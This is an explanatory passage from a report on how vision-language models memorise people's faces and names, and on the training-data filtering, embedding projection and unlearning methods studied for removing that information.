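Some of this apparent recognition may come from remembering the photograph. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced a public figure's face in well-known photographs with an artificial face and asked models who was pictured. Kimi-K3 still named the public figure in 62.1% of its responses, and the highest rate for any model was 72.7%. Kimi-K3 often accepted the whole photograph as authentic even when it could tell that the new face, shown alone, belonged to someone else.

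A test that uses famous photographs may therefore overstate how well a model would recognise the same person in a new photograph. The bookkeeper has no famous photographs, but a model that had memorised her staff portrait might be able to name her from it and still fail to recognise her in a photograph taken at the fair.

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, studied this difference between memorizing a picture and learning to recognize the person in it. They trained Gemma 3, an open VLM, to name 100 invented people from artificial photographs, then tested it on a new picture of each person. When they repeated the same training picture of each person, accuracy improved for about 25 passes through the data and then fell, but it became nearly perfect when they used a different picture in each pass. Larger versions of the model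 did better.

This suggests that 50 copies of a staff portrait would teach a model less about the bookkeeper's face than 50 different photographs. But the experiment probably makes learning a person look easier than it is. The model only had to learn 100 names, and naming people was the whole purpose of the training. The pictures of each invented person also shared features such as hairstyle, clothing and background, and some of the success must have come from clues other than the face. Models that Wen and colleagues trained only on written descriptions of these people still named about 35% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 1% for guessing.

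### How recognition falls with fame

Research on objects suggests that the first few appearances matter most. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that CLIP's performance on a concept rises in proportion to the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the training data. If this pattern holds, going from 2 to 20 photographs would help about as much as going from 20 to 200. Hintersdorf and colleagues found a similar relationship for people.

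Averages hide large differences among rare items, though. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports results for rare object classes in a dataset of 15 million pairs. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 82% for six classes that appeared once and from 12% to 74% for five that appeared twice. It was 48% and 20% for the two classes that never appeared. This could be because some class names are descriptive. A model that has learned what terriers look like can probably recognise a Dandie Dinmont Terrier. A person's name gives much weaker clues about their face, so people are probably harder to learn from one or two examples.

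Image generators provide more direct evidence about people, although they work in the opposite direction, from a name to a face. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four generators the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. Resemblance increased with the number of visits to a person's page (correlations between 0.36 and 0.53).

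They also made up a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and tried to tell from the generated faces which names were real. They measured this by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the least famous tenth of the people, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, so the generators treated their names much like invented ones. Unlike the bookkeeper, these people were still famous enough to have a Wikipedia page and a photograph.

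InternVL3.5 could not name most of the celebrities that Shahgir and colleagues tested it on, so even fame doesn't guarantee recognition. In pilot experiments, their VLMs recognised East Asian male celebrities more consistently than African male ones. The number of appearances a model needs to learn someone's name therefore seems to depend on the model and perhaps on the person's ethnicity.

### Someone with two captioned photographs

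None of these studies measured how often a VLM can name a private individual who appears in two captioned photographs among billions. In small models, a single image can leave a detectable trace under favourable conditions. The 25% figure comes from a small dataset, 50 repetitions and a test that already included the right name, so it can't be taken as the bookkeeper's chance of being named.

A model can also retain a trace of information that is too weak for anyone to extract the information itself. Wen and colleagues printed an irrelevant number on each training picture and later tested whether the model had memorised it. After 100 training passes, they could distinguish the right number from someone else's with an AUC of about 0.7, but they almost always failed to make the model produce it. The same might be true of names that a model has seen only a few times.

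Websites often copy pictures, so the bookkeeper's two photographs may appear dozens of times in the training data if her portrait is on several business directories. This could make a model more likely to associate her name with her face. But she may share her name with hundreds of people, whose photographs would link it to other faces and could make that association less likely. Hintersdorf and colleagues assumed that their celebrities' names were distinctive, which is much less reasonable for private individuals.

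A positive result would also be harder to trust. In Webster and Furon's test, seven out of eight people were in the training data, so false positives made up a tiny share of the detections. If only 1 in 100 were in the training data, a test of 10,000 people that performed as well as ViT-H-14 did at a false positive rate of 0.25% would correctly detect about 36 people and wrongly detect about 25. This assumes that private individuals are as easy to detect as celebrities, which is optimistic.

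A VLM asked to name the bookkeeper from memory would most likely decline or give a wrong name, which fits what Shahariar and colleagues found. But as with face matching, even a weak association could help someone with a shortlist of her colleagues.

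## Can developers keep identities out of a model during training?

A developer can try to keep a model from learning to connect the bookkeeper's face with her name by blurring the faces in the training pictures or replacing the names in the captions. The developer can also remove descriptions of people's bodies, such as their age or eye colour, from the examples that teach a VLM how to talk about images. This keeps the model from learning to connect a picture with a description of the person in it, which could help a user narrow down a list of candidates.

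### Blurring faces

Software must detect faces before it can blur them. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced CommonPool in *DataComp* and ran a face detector over it. The download script blurs every detected face by default, but users can switch this off. Blurring seems to reduce general performance only slightly. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found that obscuring faces in a standard collection of labelled photographs lowered recognition accuracy by at most 1%.

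Webster and Furon ran their name extraction test on CLIP models trained on DataComp's blurred images. The table shows the percentage of people whose names they extracted from these models and from two models trained on LAION-2B without blurring.

| CLIP model | Faces in training data | 99.5% precision, all photographs | 95% precision, all photographs | 95% precision, ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
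| ViT-H-14, DataComp | Blurred | 16.45 | 29.80 | 25.33 |
| ViT-L-14, DataComp | Blurred | 1.90 | 24.92 | 13.23 |
| ViT-H-14, LAION-2B | Not blurred | 0.65 | 38.55 | 29.96 |
| ViT-G-14, LAION-2B | Not blurred | 32.53 | 47.42 | 41.68 |

Blurring faces clearly did not keep names out of the models. At 95% precision, ViT-H-14 yielded about 30% of the names after training on blurred faces, compared with 39% after training on unblurred ones. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of blurring. Webster and Furon chose their members by counting names in LAION-2B's captions, so some of these people may be rare in DataComp or missing from it.

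### Why the names survived

Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was probably too weak. DataComp used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This spreads the information in a face over a wider area without deleting it. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) tested how much information survives blurring, using digits and number plates to avoid identifying real people. When they knew the exact blurring software, they could partly reverse the blur, which raised the share of characters that a number plate reader got right from 35% to 88%.

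A second test is closer to what happens when CLIP trains on blurred faces with names. A classifier trained on blurred digits with their correct labels correctly identified 98% of blurred handwritten digits and 84% of blurred house numbers. When the researchers replaced each digit with a single block of its average colour, accuracy fell to about 20%. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than telling thousands of faces apart, so these figures don't predict how well a model would learn blurred faces.

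Missed faces are another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 CommonPool images and found 854 that showed a real face although the detector had found none. In 52 of these, a name appeared in the caption or the picture. At that rate, the whole pool would contain between 6 and 7 million images with an unblurred face and a name. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). The count leaves out group photographs in which the detector found some faces and missed others.

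The models may also have learned from hair, clothing or setting. When Webster and Furon cropped their test photographs tightly to the face, the share of names they extracted from DataComp's ViT-L-14 fell from 36.25% to 2.11%. (Their main results give 24.92% for this model, a difference they don't explain.) The same crop reduced the share by less than half for ViT-G-14, which had trained on unblurred faces. The DataComp model therefore relied more on what surrounds a face, which is to be expected if the faces in its training pictures were hard to see.

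Those surroundings weren't enough by themselves, since extraction from ViT-L-14 fell to 0.25% when the face was heavily blurred and everything else was left visible. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had surprisingly little effect on systems that match people across images. But such systems typically compare pictures taken close together in time, when people are still wearing the same clothes.

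All three explanations are probably partly right. Telling them apart would require training the same model on the same pictures with the faces fully removed, then repeating the extraction. Webster and Furon blurred only their test photographs, so their result shows that the model needs to see a face, but not that stronger blurring during training would have stopped it from learning names. Even then, a model might learn about faces in general. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) found that image classifiers trained on blurred faces had fewer units that respond to unblurred faces, but still had some.

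Stronger blurring would have had little effect on general image recognition. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on images with faces obscured in different ways and tested it on ImageNet, the collection that Yang and colleagues used. It scored 64.83% with faces unchanged, 64.35% with Gaussian blur, 64.38% with black boxes over the faces and 64.83% with each face replaced by its average colour. Performance fell more on tasks that involve people's bodies. For example, black boxes lowered one measure of pose estimation from 63.5 to 61.0.

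### Replacing names in captions

If no caption of the bookkeeper's picture includes her name, the captions can't teach a model to connect her name to the picture. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) removed people's names from the captions in *Conceptual 12M*, a dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs. They used language software to find the names and replaced each with the same placeholder, which changed about a quarter of the captions. The dataset's predecessor had also replaced names, mainly to make the captions easier to learn. They dropped most of the predecessor's edits but kept this one to protect privacy.

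Replacing a name with a placeholder works better than deleting it. *PrivacyMind* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that deleting a name can leave a sentence without a subject, and that a language model trained on such sentences may write broken ones itself. But the software has to find the name first, and it makes mistakes. In one *Conceptual 12M* caption, a list of keywords for a sea-life wallpaper, it replaced a phrase that apparently had nothing to do with a person.

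Names also appear inside pictures. Hong and colleagues ran an automated tool on a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool image-caption pairs. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the visible text of 3.3 million images, though many of these were false alarms. If the bookkeeper's employer posted a picture of its staff page with a name under each portrait, removing names from the captions would still leave her name next to her face. A developer would have to remove text from the images too, which would make it harder to teach a model to read signs and documents.

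Removing every name from the training data also stops a model from naming public figures. *Inserting Faces inside Captions* (2024) calls the name a key element of a public figure's caption, and proposes identifying people and adding their names after the model has written the caption, which requires no extra training. A developer could use this approach to name only people on an approved list. But anyone else could attach a face recognition system with a different list, so the approach would protect private individuals only within the developer's own product.

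The developer could instead keep well-known names in the training data and replace all the others. The rule could use a list like the one Hong and colleagues used for their audit, which covers about 48,000 people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. Nobody would have to recognise faces to apply the rule, because it matches names. However, it would keep the name of a bookkeeper who shares it with a famous footballer, and it would remove the names of most local politicians.

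A newer method, *Unsafe2Safe* (2026), changes both the image and its caption. It uses a model to list up to ten privacy risks in the image and to write a public caption without identities, brand names or visible text. An image generator then uses that caption to change every person and every risky object. In principle, this also replaces the clothing and badges that blurring leaves visible, but applying it to billions of images would cost far more than blurring them.

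### Removing descriptions of people's bodies

In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025) cleaned the two datasets used to train LLaVA, one with 558,000 captioned images and the other with 665,000 instruction examples. They looked for mentions of five attributes: age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. Gender was by far the most common, with about 200,000 mentions in the instruction questions and about as many in the answers.

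The researchers had GPT-4o apply three rules. If a question asked about one of the attributes, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a standard refusal. If only the answer mentioned an attribute, it rewrote the answer in neutral terms, so that "an elderly woman is selling plants" would become "a person is selling plants". It left everything else unchanged. The researchers checked 500 examples by hand and found 146 that needed cleaning. GPT-4o had correctly fixed 132 of these (90.4%), but it had also flagged 28 examples that contained none of the attributes.

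They then trained a 7B and a 0.5B model on the cleaned data, and trained the same models on the original data for comparison. Their benchmark, PRISM, has 2,200 images. It tests explicit refusal with direct questions about an attribute, with and without an instruction not to refuse. It tests leakage in open descriptions by prompting the model to describe the image or the people in it, then checking whether the answer mentions any of the five attributes. GPT and Gemini models graded the answers.

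| 7B model, graded by GPT | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a direct question | 9.61% | 98.52% |
| Refused when told not to refuse | 7.09% | 96.27% |
| Open descriptions with none of the five attributes | 6.30% | 91.64% |

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. InternVL3-8B was counted as refusing 63% of direct questions, often because it answered that the attribute was hard to determine, but only 27% of its open descriptions mentioned none of the five attributes. Measuring only refusals would miss most of what the model reveals. Even the cleaned 7B model mentioned at least one attribute in about 8% of its descriptions.

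Safe-LLaVA may still have the information, because it learned to decline from thousands of refusals in the cleaned data, and the researchers didn't clean the data used to train its CLIP image encoder. Kim and colleagues found no loss on general benchmarks, but the low rate of leakage in descriptions means losing some useful details. PRISM counts "a woman is selling tomato plants" as a leak, and blind users asked OpenAI to preserve this kind of description.

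PRISM doesn't test names or face matching. A model trained on the cleaned data might decline to give the bookkeeper's age but still match her to her staff portrait.

### Removing identity directions from embeddings

Blurring and caption cleaning require retraining the image encoder. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding method for existing encoders, called Identity Sanitization Projection (ISP). It changes the embeddings an encoder produces but not the encoder itself.

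An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. ISP finds the directions in which people differ from one another and flattens them, much as a shadow on the floor keeps an object's position in the room but loses its height. Two people whose embeddings differed only in those directions would end up with the same embedding.

To find the directions, the researchers took 20 photographs of each of 320 people and averaged each person's embeddings. The averaging mostly cancels out differences in pose, lighting and background. They subtracted the overall average from each person's average and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to rank the directions along which the results vary most. If the columns of a matrix U are the top r directions, each embedding z becomes

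z̃ = Pz / ‖Pz‖, where P = I − UUᵀ

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and subtracting UUᵀ removes the part of z that lies along the chosen directions. Dividing by the length ‖Pz‖ gives all embeddings the same length again. For CLIP, the researchers removed 192 directions from its 512-dimensional embeddings.

They then trained a simple matcher on the embeddings and tested it on 80 new people from each of two celebrity datasets. The table shows CLIP's true match rate, in percent, at a target false match rate of 0.01%. The last column uses directions estimated from the other dataset.

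| Test set | Photographs per person for the matcher | Before ISP | After ISP | After ISP, other dataset's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1 | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| CelebA | 16 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| VGGFace2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| VGGFace2 | 16 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

On CelebA, the matcher still found at least 10% of true matches, whereas chance would be 0.01%. George and colleagues describe the remaining leakage as close to chance, which is fair only for some of the VGGFace2 results. In one case, ISP with the other dataset's directions made matching more accurate. The tests were also too small to measure a false match rate of 0.01%. CelebA's had about 6,400 different-person pairs, so a single false match gives a rate of 0.016%.

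A matcher that could also use non-linear patterns found almost no matches after ISP. Oddly, it did worse than the simple matcher on CelebA, possibly because it was poorly trained. The researchers say that ISP offers no guarantee against non-linear methods.

CLIP kept 98% to 101% of its original accuracy at classifying ordinary images, depending on the test. An encoder designed to detect copied images lost about 15%. These tests don't show whether a VLM could still describe people well with the changed embeddings. LLaVA uses a set of features for each picture instead of one embedding, so a developer would have to adapt the method and test it again.

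ISP seems most useful to a company that stores embeddings for image search and worries that someone might steal them. It adds less than a millisecond per query. It offers little protection when the encoder is public, because anyone can run the encoder without the projection.

### Retraining and released models

The computation needed for prevention depends on which part of the model has to change. Kim and colleagues retrained their models on two to four high-end graphics processors, although cleaning the training data used about 3 billion GPT-4o tokens. To remove names from CLIP in the same way, a developer would have to clean billions of image-text pairs, train the encoder from scratch, and then retrain every VLM built on it. Avoiding this work is the main attraction of unlearning, which changes a model that has already been trained.

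Prevention also doesn't change models and datasets that people have already downloaded. Hong and colleagues report more than two million downloads of the DataComp datasets. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in their CommonPool sample no longer worked, but anyone who had downloaded the pictures earlier could still train on them. If the bookkeeper's running club took down its newsletter, her photograph could remain in copies downloaded earlier.

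Outsiders usually can't check which of these measures a company has used because, as Hong and colleagues note, companies often don't disclose their training data. OpenAI's exclusion of websites that aggregate personal information filters by source, so it wouldn't necessarily catch a staff page or a club newsletter. Even if a developer named CommonPool as its source, outsiders wouldn't know whether the model had trained on blurred faces, since the blurring is optional.

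## How does unlearning make a model forget a person?

Suppose a VLM has learned where the bookkeeper lives. When a user uploads her staff portrait and asks "Where does this person live?", the model outputs "Elmsworth" (a fictional town) with 80% probability. The bookkeeper asks the developer to remove this information, and the developer chooses unlearning.

### The model that never saw her

Ideally, the developer would end up with the model it would have had if her data had never been in the training set. De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*, express this as a distance. If θᵣ stands for the parameters of a model retrained without her data, unlearning should find parameters θᵤ that minimise

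d(θᵤ, θᵣ)

where d measures how far apart the two models are. The retrained model wouldn't necessarily answer "I don't know". It might guess another town, and it could still read a road sign behind her.

Exact unlearning reaches this ideal by retraining the model. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes training from scratch without a person's data as a certificate that the data are gone. SISA, a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation, splits the training data into parts so that the developer only has to retrain on some of them. If the data are in 20 equal parts and the bookkeeper's portrait is in one, this saves most of the work. If copies of the portrait are in ten parts, it saves much less. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* that SISA needs extra storage and that the developer must maintain the partition for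 as long as the model is in use. SISA also doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Fully retraining a large VLM is "computationally prohibitive", according to *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). A developer could collect removal requests and retrain once for all of them, but the next batch would require another full training run. People who build on someone else's released model usually can't retrain it from scratch, because they don't have the original training data.

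Most research is therefore on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing parameters for a few steps and gives up the guarantee. The developer can't measure how far the result is from a retrained model without training one, so researchers test these methods in small experiments where they can train both models.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU*, a widely used test of this kind. They trained language models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. The models must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. *TOFU* contains only text, but researchers have since applied the same methods to VLMs.

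### Gradient ascent

During training, a model's loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability it gives that answer. For "Elmsworth" the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Ordinary training changes the parameters θ to lower the loss. Gradient ascent changes them in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ + η∇L(forget set)

Here L is the average loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η sets the size of each step. Once the probability of "Elmsworth" falls to 8%, the loss is about 2.5 and the model will usually name another town. The developer could stop there, but the loss has no upper limit, so further steps keep raising it.

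The steps also don't get smaller. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If "Elmsworth" is a single word in the model's vocabulary and has probability p, the gradient with respect to its score has size 1 − p. This is 0.2 at the start, when p is 80%, rises to 0.92 when p is 8%, and approaches 1 as p falls further. Gradient ascent therefore takes its largest steps after the model has stopped giving the answer, and every step changes parameters that other answers depend on.

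In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning by gradient ascent can lead to what they call "catastrophic collapse". When they used it to forget 1% of *TOFU*, the model most closely matched a retrained model at the sixth step, then quickly got worse. With larger forget sets, the p-value of the test comparing the two models never reached 0.05. The unlearned model's general performance fell to zero and it produced gibberish, which a retrained model wouldn't do. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that developers could use to decide when to stop.

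### Using data about other people

Gradient difference adds examples from the retain set:

L_GD = −L(forget set) + L(retain set)

For each question about the bookkeeper, the developer might add one about an engineer whose information should stay in the model. Minimising L_GD makes the model worse at saying where the bookkeeper lives and better at saying where the engineer lives. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a version with an adjustable weight on the two terms. Setting the weight automatically from the sizes of the two gradients gave 40% higher general performance on *TOFU* than the standard method, with about the same amount of forgetting.

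The forget term still has no limit, however, and the retain term directly protects only what its examples cover. Maini and colleagues found that retain data helped, but models trained with it could still start producing gibberish after two passes through the forget set. Forgetting also did more damage to knowledge that was more similar to the forgotten authors. When a model forgot 5% of the authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about general facts hardly changed. This suggests that making a VLM forget the bookkeeper might damage its knowledge of her colleagues more than its knowledge of heads of state.

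KL minimisation also uses retain data, but compares the model with its original version instead of with the right answers:

L_KL = −L(forget set) + average KL(P‖Q) on the retain set

P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the original and current models give to w as the next word. KL(P‖Q) is the sum of P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) over all words, which is zero when P and Q are identical. If the original model gave the engineer's town a probability of 70% and a neighbouring town 20%, gradient difference would push the 70% towards 100%, while KL minimisation would penalise changes to either probability.

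KL minimisation uses the same forget term as gradient ascent, so it can collapse in the same way. It can also forget too little. In *Single Image Unlearning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that the two terms conflict when the original model gives the target's name a high probability, because staying close to the original then means keeping the name. They found that a model unlearned this way could avoid a person's name and still answer questions about the person correctly.

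### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push weaker as the answer becomes less likely. Let r be the current probability of the answer divided by its original probability. For one example, the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, this loss has a lower limit of zero. Its gradient is the same as that of gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

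W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1, so W = 1 and the two methods make the same update. Suppose β = 0.1 and the probability of "Elmsworth" has fallen by a factor of ten billion. Then r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^β = 0.1, and W = 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

| Fall in the answer's probability | Weight in gradient ascent | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | NPO weight, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
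| 100 times | 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 times | 1 | 0.48 | Below 0.001 |
| 10 billion times | 1 | 0.18 | Below 0.001 |

A ten-billion-fold drop in probability is extreme for a single word but not for a sentence, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word in a ten-word sentence becomes ten times less likely, the sentence becomes ten billion times less likely.

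The falling weight limits collapse because examples that the model has already forgotten contribute less and less to each update. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by about 100 with gradient ascent, but might only double it with NPO.

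In the experiments, NPO worked best when combined with a retain term. This combination was the only method to get a p-value above 0.05 when forgetting 10% of *TOFU* while preserving most of the model's general performance. With a larger weight on the retain term, it passed that threshold even when forgetting 90%. The unlearned model typically gave fluent but wrong answers, so the VLM in the example might say that the bookkeeper lives in another town.

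The same weight can also stop the forgetting too early. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used β = 0.9 for its NPO tests. With that setting, the weight is down to 0.22 when the probability of "Elmsworth" has fallen from 80% to 8%. At 8%, a user who asked repeatedly would still see the right answer about once in 12 tries. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

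A newer comparison, in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), shows that the best choice of method depends on how much the model has to forget. The paper combined each method with a KL term and scored forgetting and general performance out of 100. When the model had to forget 1% of *TOFU*, gradient ascent scored 75 on forgetting and 36 on general performance, while NPO scored 59 and 68. When it had to forget 10%, gradient ascent scored only 2 on forgetting and NPO scored 57.

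### What the four methods do to vision language models

Most tests first teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. Guang and colleagues argue that such facts may be stored in a small share of the parameters, unlike knowledge from the original training. They therefore used facts from Wikipedia about 500 public figures that the models already knew. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B after attempts to make it forget 30% of these people. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers to classification questions with a photograph. The last column gives accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

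| Method | People to forget | Other people | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.44 | 62.11 | 90.07 |
| Gradient ascent | Garbled output | Garbled output | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 13.98 | 62.68 | 86.20 |
| KL minimisation | 59.01 | 62.20 | 89.51 |
| NPO | 50.67 | 52.58 | 89.53 |

Gradient ascent made the model unusable, and KL minimisation changed almost nothing. NPO wasn't selective, lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points for both groups. Gradient difference apparently removed the link from the forgotten people's faces to the facts about them but left the facts in place, since the model still answered 62% of questions about these people when given their names instead of photographs.

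Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, got different results with the same model. They trained it on 60 invented people and then tried to make it forget five of them. Before unlearning, it answered 98.6% of direct questions about the five correctly. It still answered 98.6% correctly after unlearning with KL minimisation, 97.1% with NPO and 91.9% with gradient ascent. Gradient difference reduced this to 77.6%, but also reduced accuracy on the other 55 people from 100% to 82%.

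Gradient ascent destroyed the model in one study and barely affected it in the other. The two studies differ in their data and in how many people they removed, and probably also in how strongly they applied the method. A developer who tried gradient ascent on a new model could therefore get either result.

### Single Image Unlearning

Single Image Unlearning (SIU), developed by Li and colleagues, was an early attempt to design unlearning specifically for VLMs. It aims to stop a model from recognising someone in pictures without removing facts about the person, and it needs only one photograph of them.

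The researchers showed LLaVA photographs of 190 private individuals, with their permission, to find out how a model responds to people it has never seen. They were certain that none of these people were in its training data. When asked for a name, LLaVA gave vague answers such as "a man or woman", or common first names such as John, rather than answering "I don't know". The researchers concluded that an unlearned model should answer the same way, and that a wrong name was acceptable.

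They then wrote training examples with four targets. For their main test case, Donald Trump, these were:

- **A new name.** Given his photograph and asked who it shows, the model learns to answer with a randomly chosen name, such as Jacob Campbell.
- **A new appearance.** Asked whether Trump is in the photograph, it learns to say no and to give a false description of him. Without these examples, the model connected the face with both names.
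- **Facts about the person.** Asked in text who Trump is, it learns to keep answering correctly.
- **Facts about others.** It also practises answering questions about other people, such as the singer Ed Sheeran.

Training combines the ordinary loss on these answers with a "dual masked" KL loss, which keeps the model close to its original version except where this would bring back the old name. For one example, the total is

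L = 0.9·CE + 0.75·Σₜ mₜ Σ_w k_w P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

CE is the ordinary loss, t is a position in the sentence, and P and Q are again the original and current probabilities at that position. One mask, mₜ, is 0 at the positions of the new name and 1 elsewhere. In "The person is Jacob Campbell", the KL loss therefore leaves out the last two words, where the original model would have given "Donald Trump" a high probability. The other mask, k_w, is 0 for the words "Donald" and "Trump" and 1 for all others, so the model can lower their probability anywhere in the sentence without a penalty.

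All the methods that Li and colleagues compared always prevented recognition in the training photograph. The table shows how often each also prevented it in new photographs of the same person.

| Method | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to say "I do not know" | 58.3% | 10.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| SIU | 99.0% | 90.0% |

SIU also kept the smaller model's general performance at 60.7, compared with 9.0 for gradient ascent. When removing 20 concepts at once, SIU still prevented recognition 97% of the time, while models trained with either version of gradient ascent produced only repeated words. Most of SIU's advantage seems to come from the training examples, because leaving out either mask lowered its 99% score by only five to seven percentage points.

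The unlearning affected at least one other person. In a family photograph, the unlearned model misidentified Melania Trump as well as her husband, although it recognised her when the researchers cropped the picture to show only her. They call this a "positive butterfly effect", but it means that deleting one person can change how a model identifies another.

It is unclear how well SIU would work for the bookkeeper. The reported results are for a public figure, cartoon characters and painting styles, and the researchers kept only concepts that LLaVA recognised in every picture they collected. SIU would also leave her address in the model, because it is designed to preserve such facts. And the random name it attaches to her face could belong to a real person.

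### Forgetting the address but not the apron

A model should still be able to describe the bookkeeper's green apron after forgetting where she lives. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, developed a benchmark for this called S-MLLMUn Bench. It sets three conditions, which for the bookkeeper would be:

- The model no longer answers "Elmsworth" when asked where she lives.
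- It can still say where the engineer lives.
- It can still describe both of their photographs.

The benchmark uses 1,000 invented people with computer-generated faces. Each profile also includes an unrelated medical image of an eye, which makes it harder to preserve the model's understanding of images. The researchers trained VLMs to memorise the profiles, then had them forget 5%, 10% or 15% of them. The unlearning methods could use only as many examples to retain as examples to forget, because a real developer is unlikely to have all the original data.

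Zeng and colleagues also proposed a method, the Sculpted Memory Forgetting Adapter (SMFA). It trains the model twice and compares the changes:

1. The researchers replace the answers in the forget set with refusals such as "I don't know" and train the model on these and a few retain examples. They record the change in each parameter, f.
2. Starting again from the original model, they train it only on the few retain examples and record each change, a.
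3. They discard f wherever it has the opposite sign to a and is much larger, specifically where |f| > kρ|a|. Here k is 5, and ρ is the overall size of the forgetting changes divided by that of the retaining changes.
4. They add the remaining forgetting changes to the original model.

For instance, when ρ is 2, the limit is ten times the retaining change. If retaining raises a parameter by 0.001, SMFA would discard a forgetting change of −0.02 but keep one of −0.005.

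The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B after forgetting 5% of the people. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Describing images of people to forget | Facts about them, from images | Facts about other people, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the profiles | 7.55 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| Taught the profiles | 7.56 | 7.48 | 7.69 |
| After gradient difference or KL minimisation | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
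| After learning to refuse | 6.31 | 4.77 | 6.03 |
| After SMFA | 7.02 | 4.73 | 6.56 |

SMFA preserved most of the model's ability to describe the images, but it removed only part of the knowledge it was meant to remove. Training on the profiles had raised the model's score for facts from 1.46 to 7.48, and SMFA reversed less than half of that increase. It removed barely more than simply training the model to refuse did, so its main advantage was doing less damage to the model's other abilities.

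The discarding step explains part of this. Without it, the model forgot more, but its answers about other people also got worse. With a larger k, SMFA discards fewer changes and the model forgets more, but too large a k harms what the model remembers from other images.

Both SMFA and the simpler method also teach the model to refuse, so even the partial drop in scores doesn't show that either method removed any knowledge.

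### Deletion needs her photographs

All of these methods need a forget set, meaning examples of what the model should forget. For the bookkeeper, the developer would need pictures of her and probably the address itself. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right forget set is a separate problem from removing the information in it, and *TOFU* avoids that problem by supplying the set.

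If the developer still has the training data, it could search the images for the person's face. This means running face recognition on everybody else's pictures too, and in such a large collection even an accurate system would return pictures of many strangers. Searching for the person's name would find other people who share it and miss pictures without a caption.

The developer may also have deleted the training data, perhaps to comply with privacy rules. For this case, De Min and colleagues propose that the person who wants to be forgotten supply one new portrait, which the developer discards afterwards. They tested this on models that recognise facial attributes or age groups, not on VLMs. Existing unlearning methods worked poorly, especially when the portrait looked different from the training pictures. A formal portrait of the bookkeeper might therefore do little to remove what a model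 learned from a picture of her running.

With the researchers' own method, MetaUnlearn, the developer must prepare for requests before deleting the training data. The method repeatedly picks some people, tries to make the model forget them using one picture of each, and checks whether the model's loss on their other pictures now resembles its loss on pictures of people who were not in its training data. From these trials it learns a loss function that the developer can later apply to a real request in one step, without anyone else's data.

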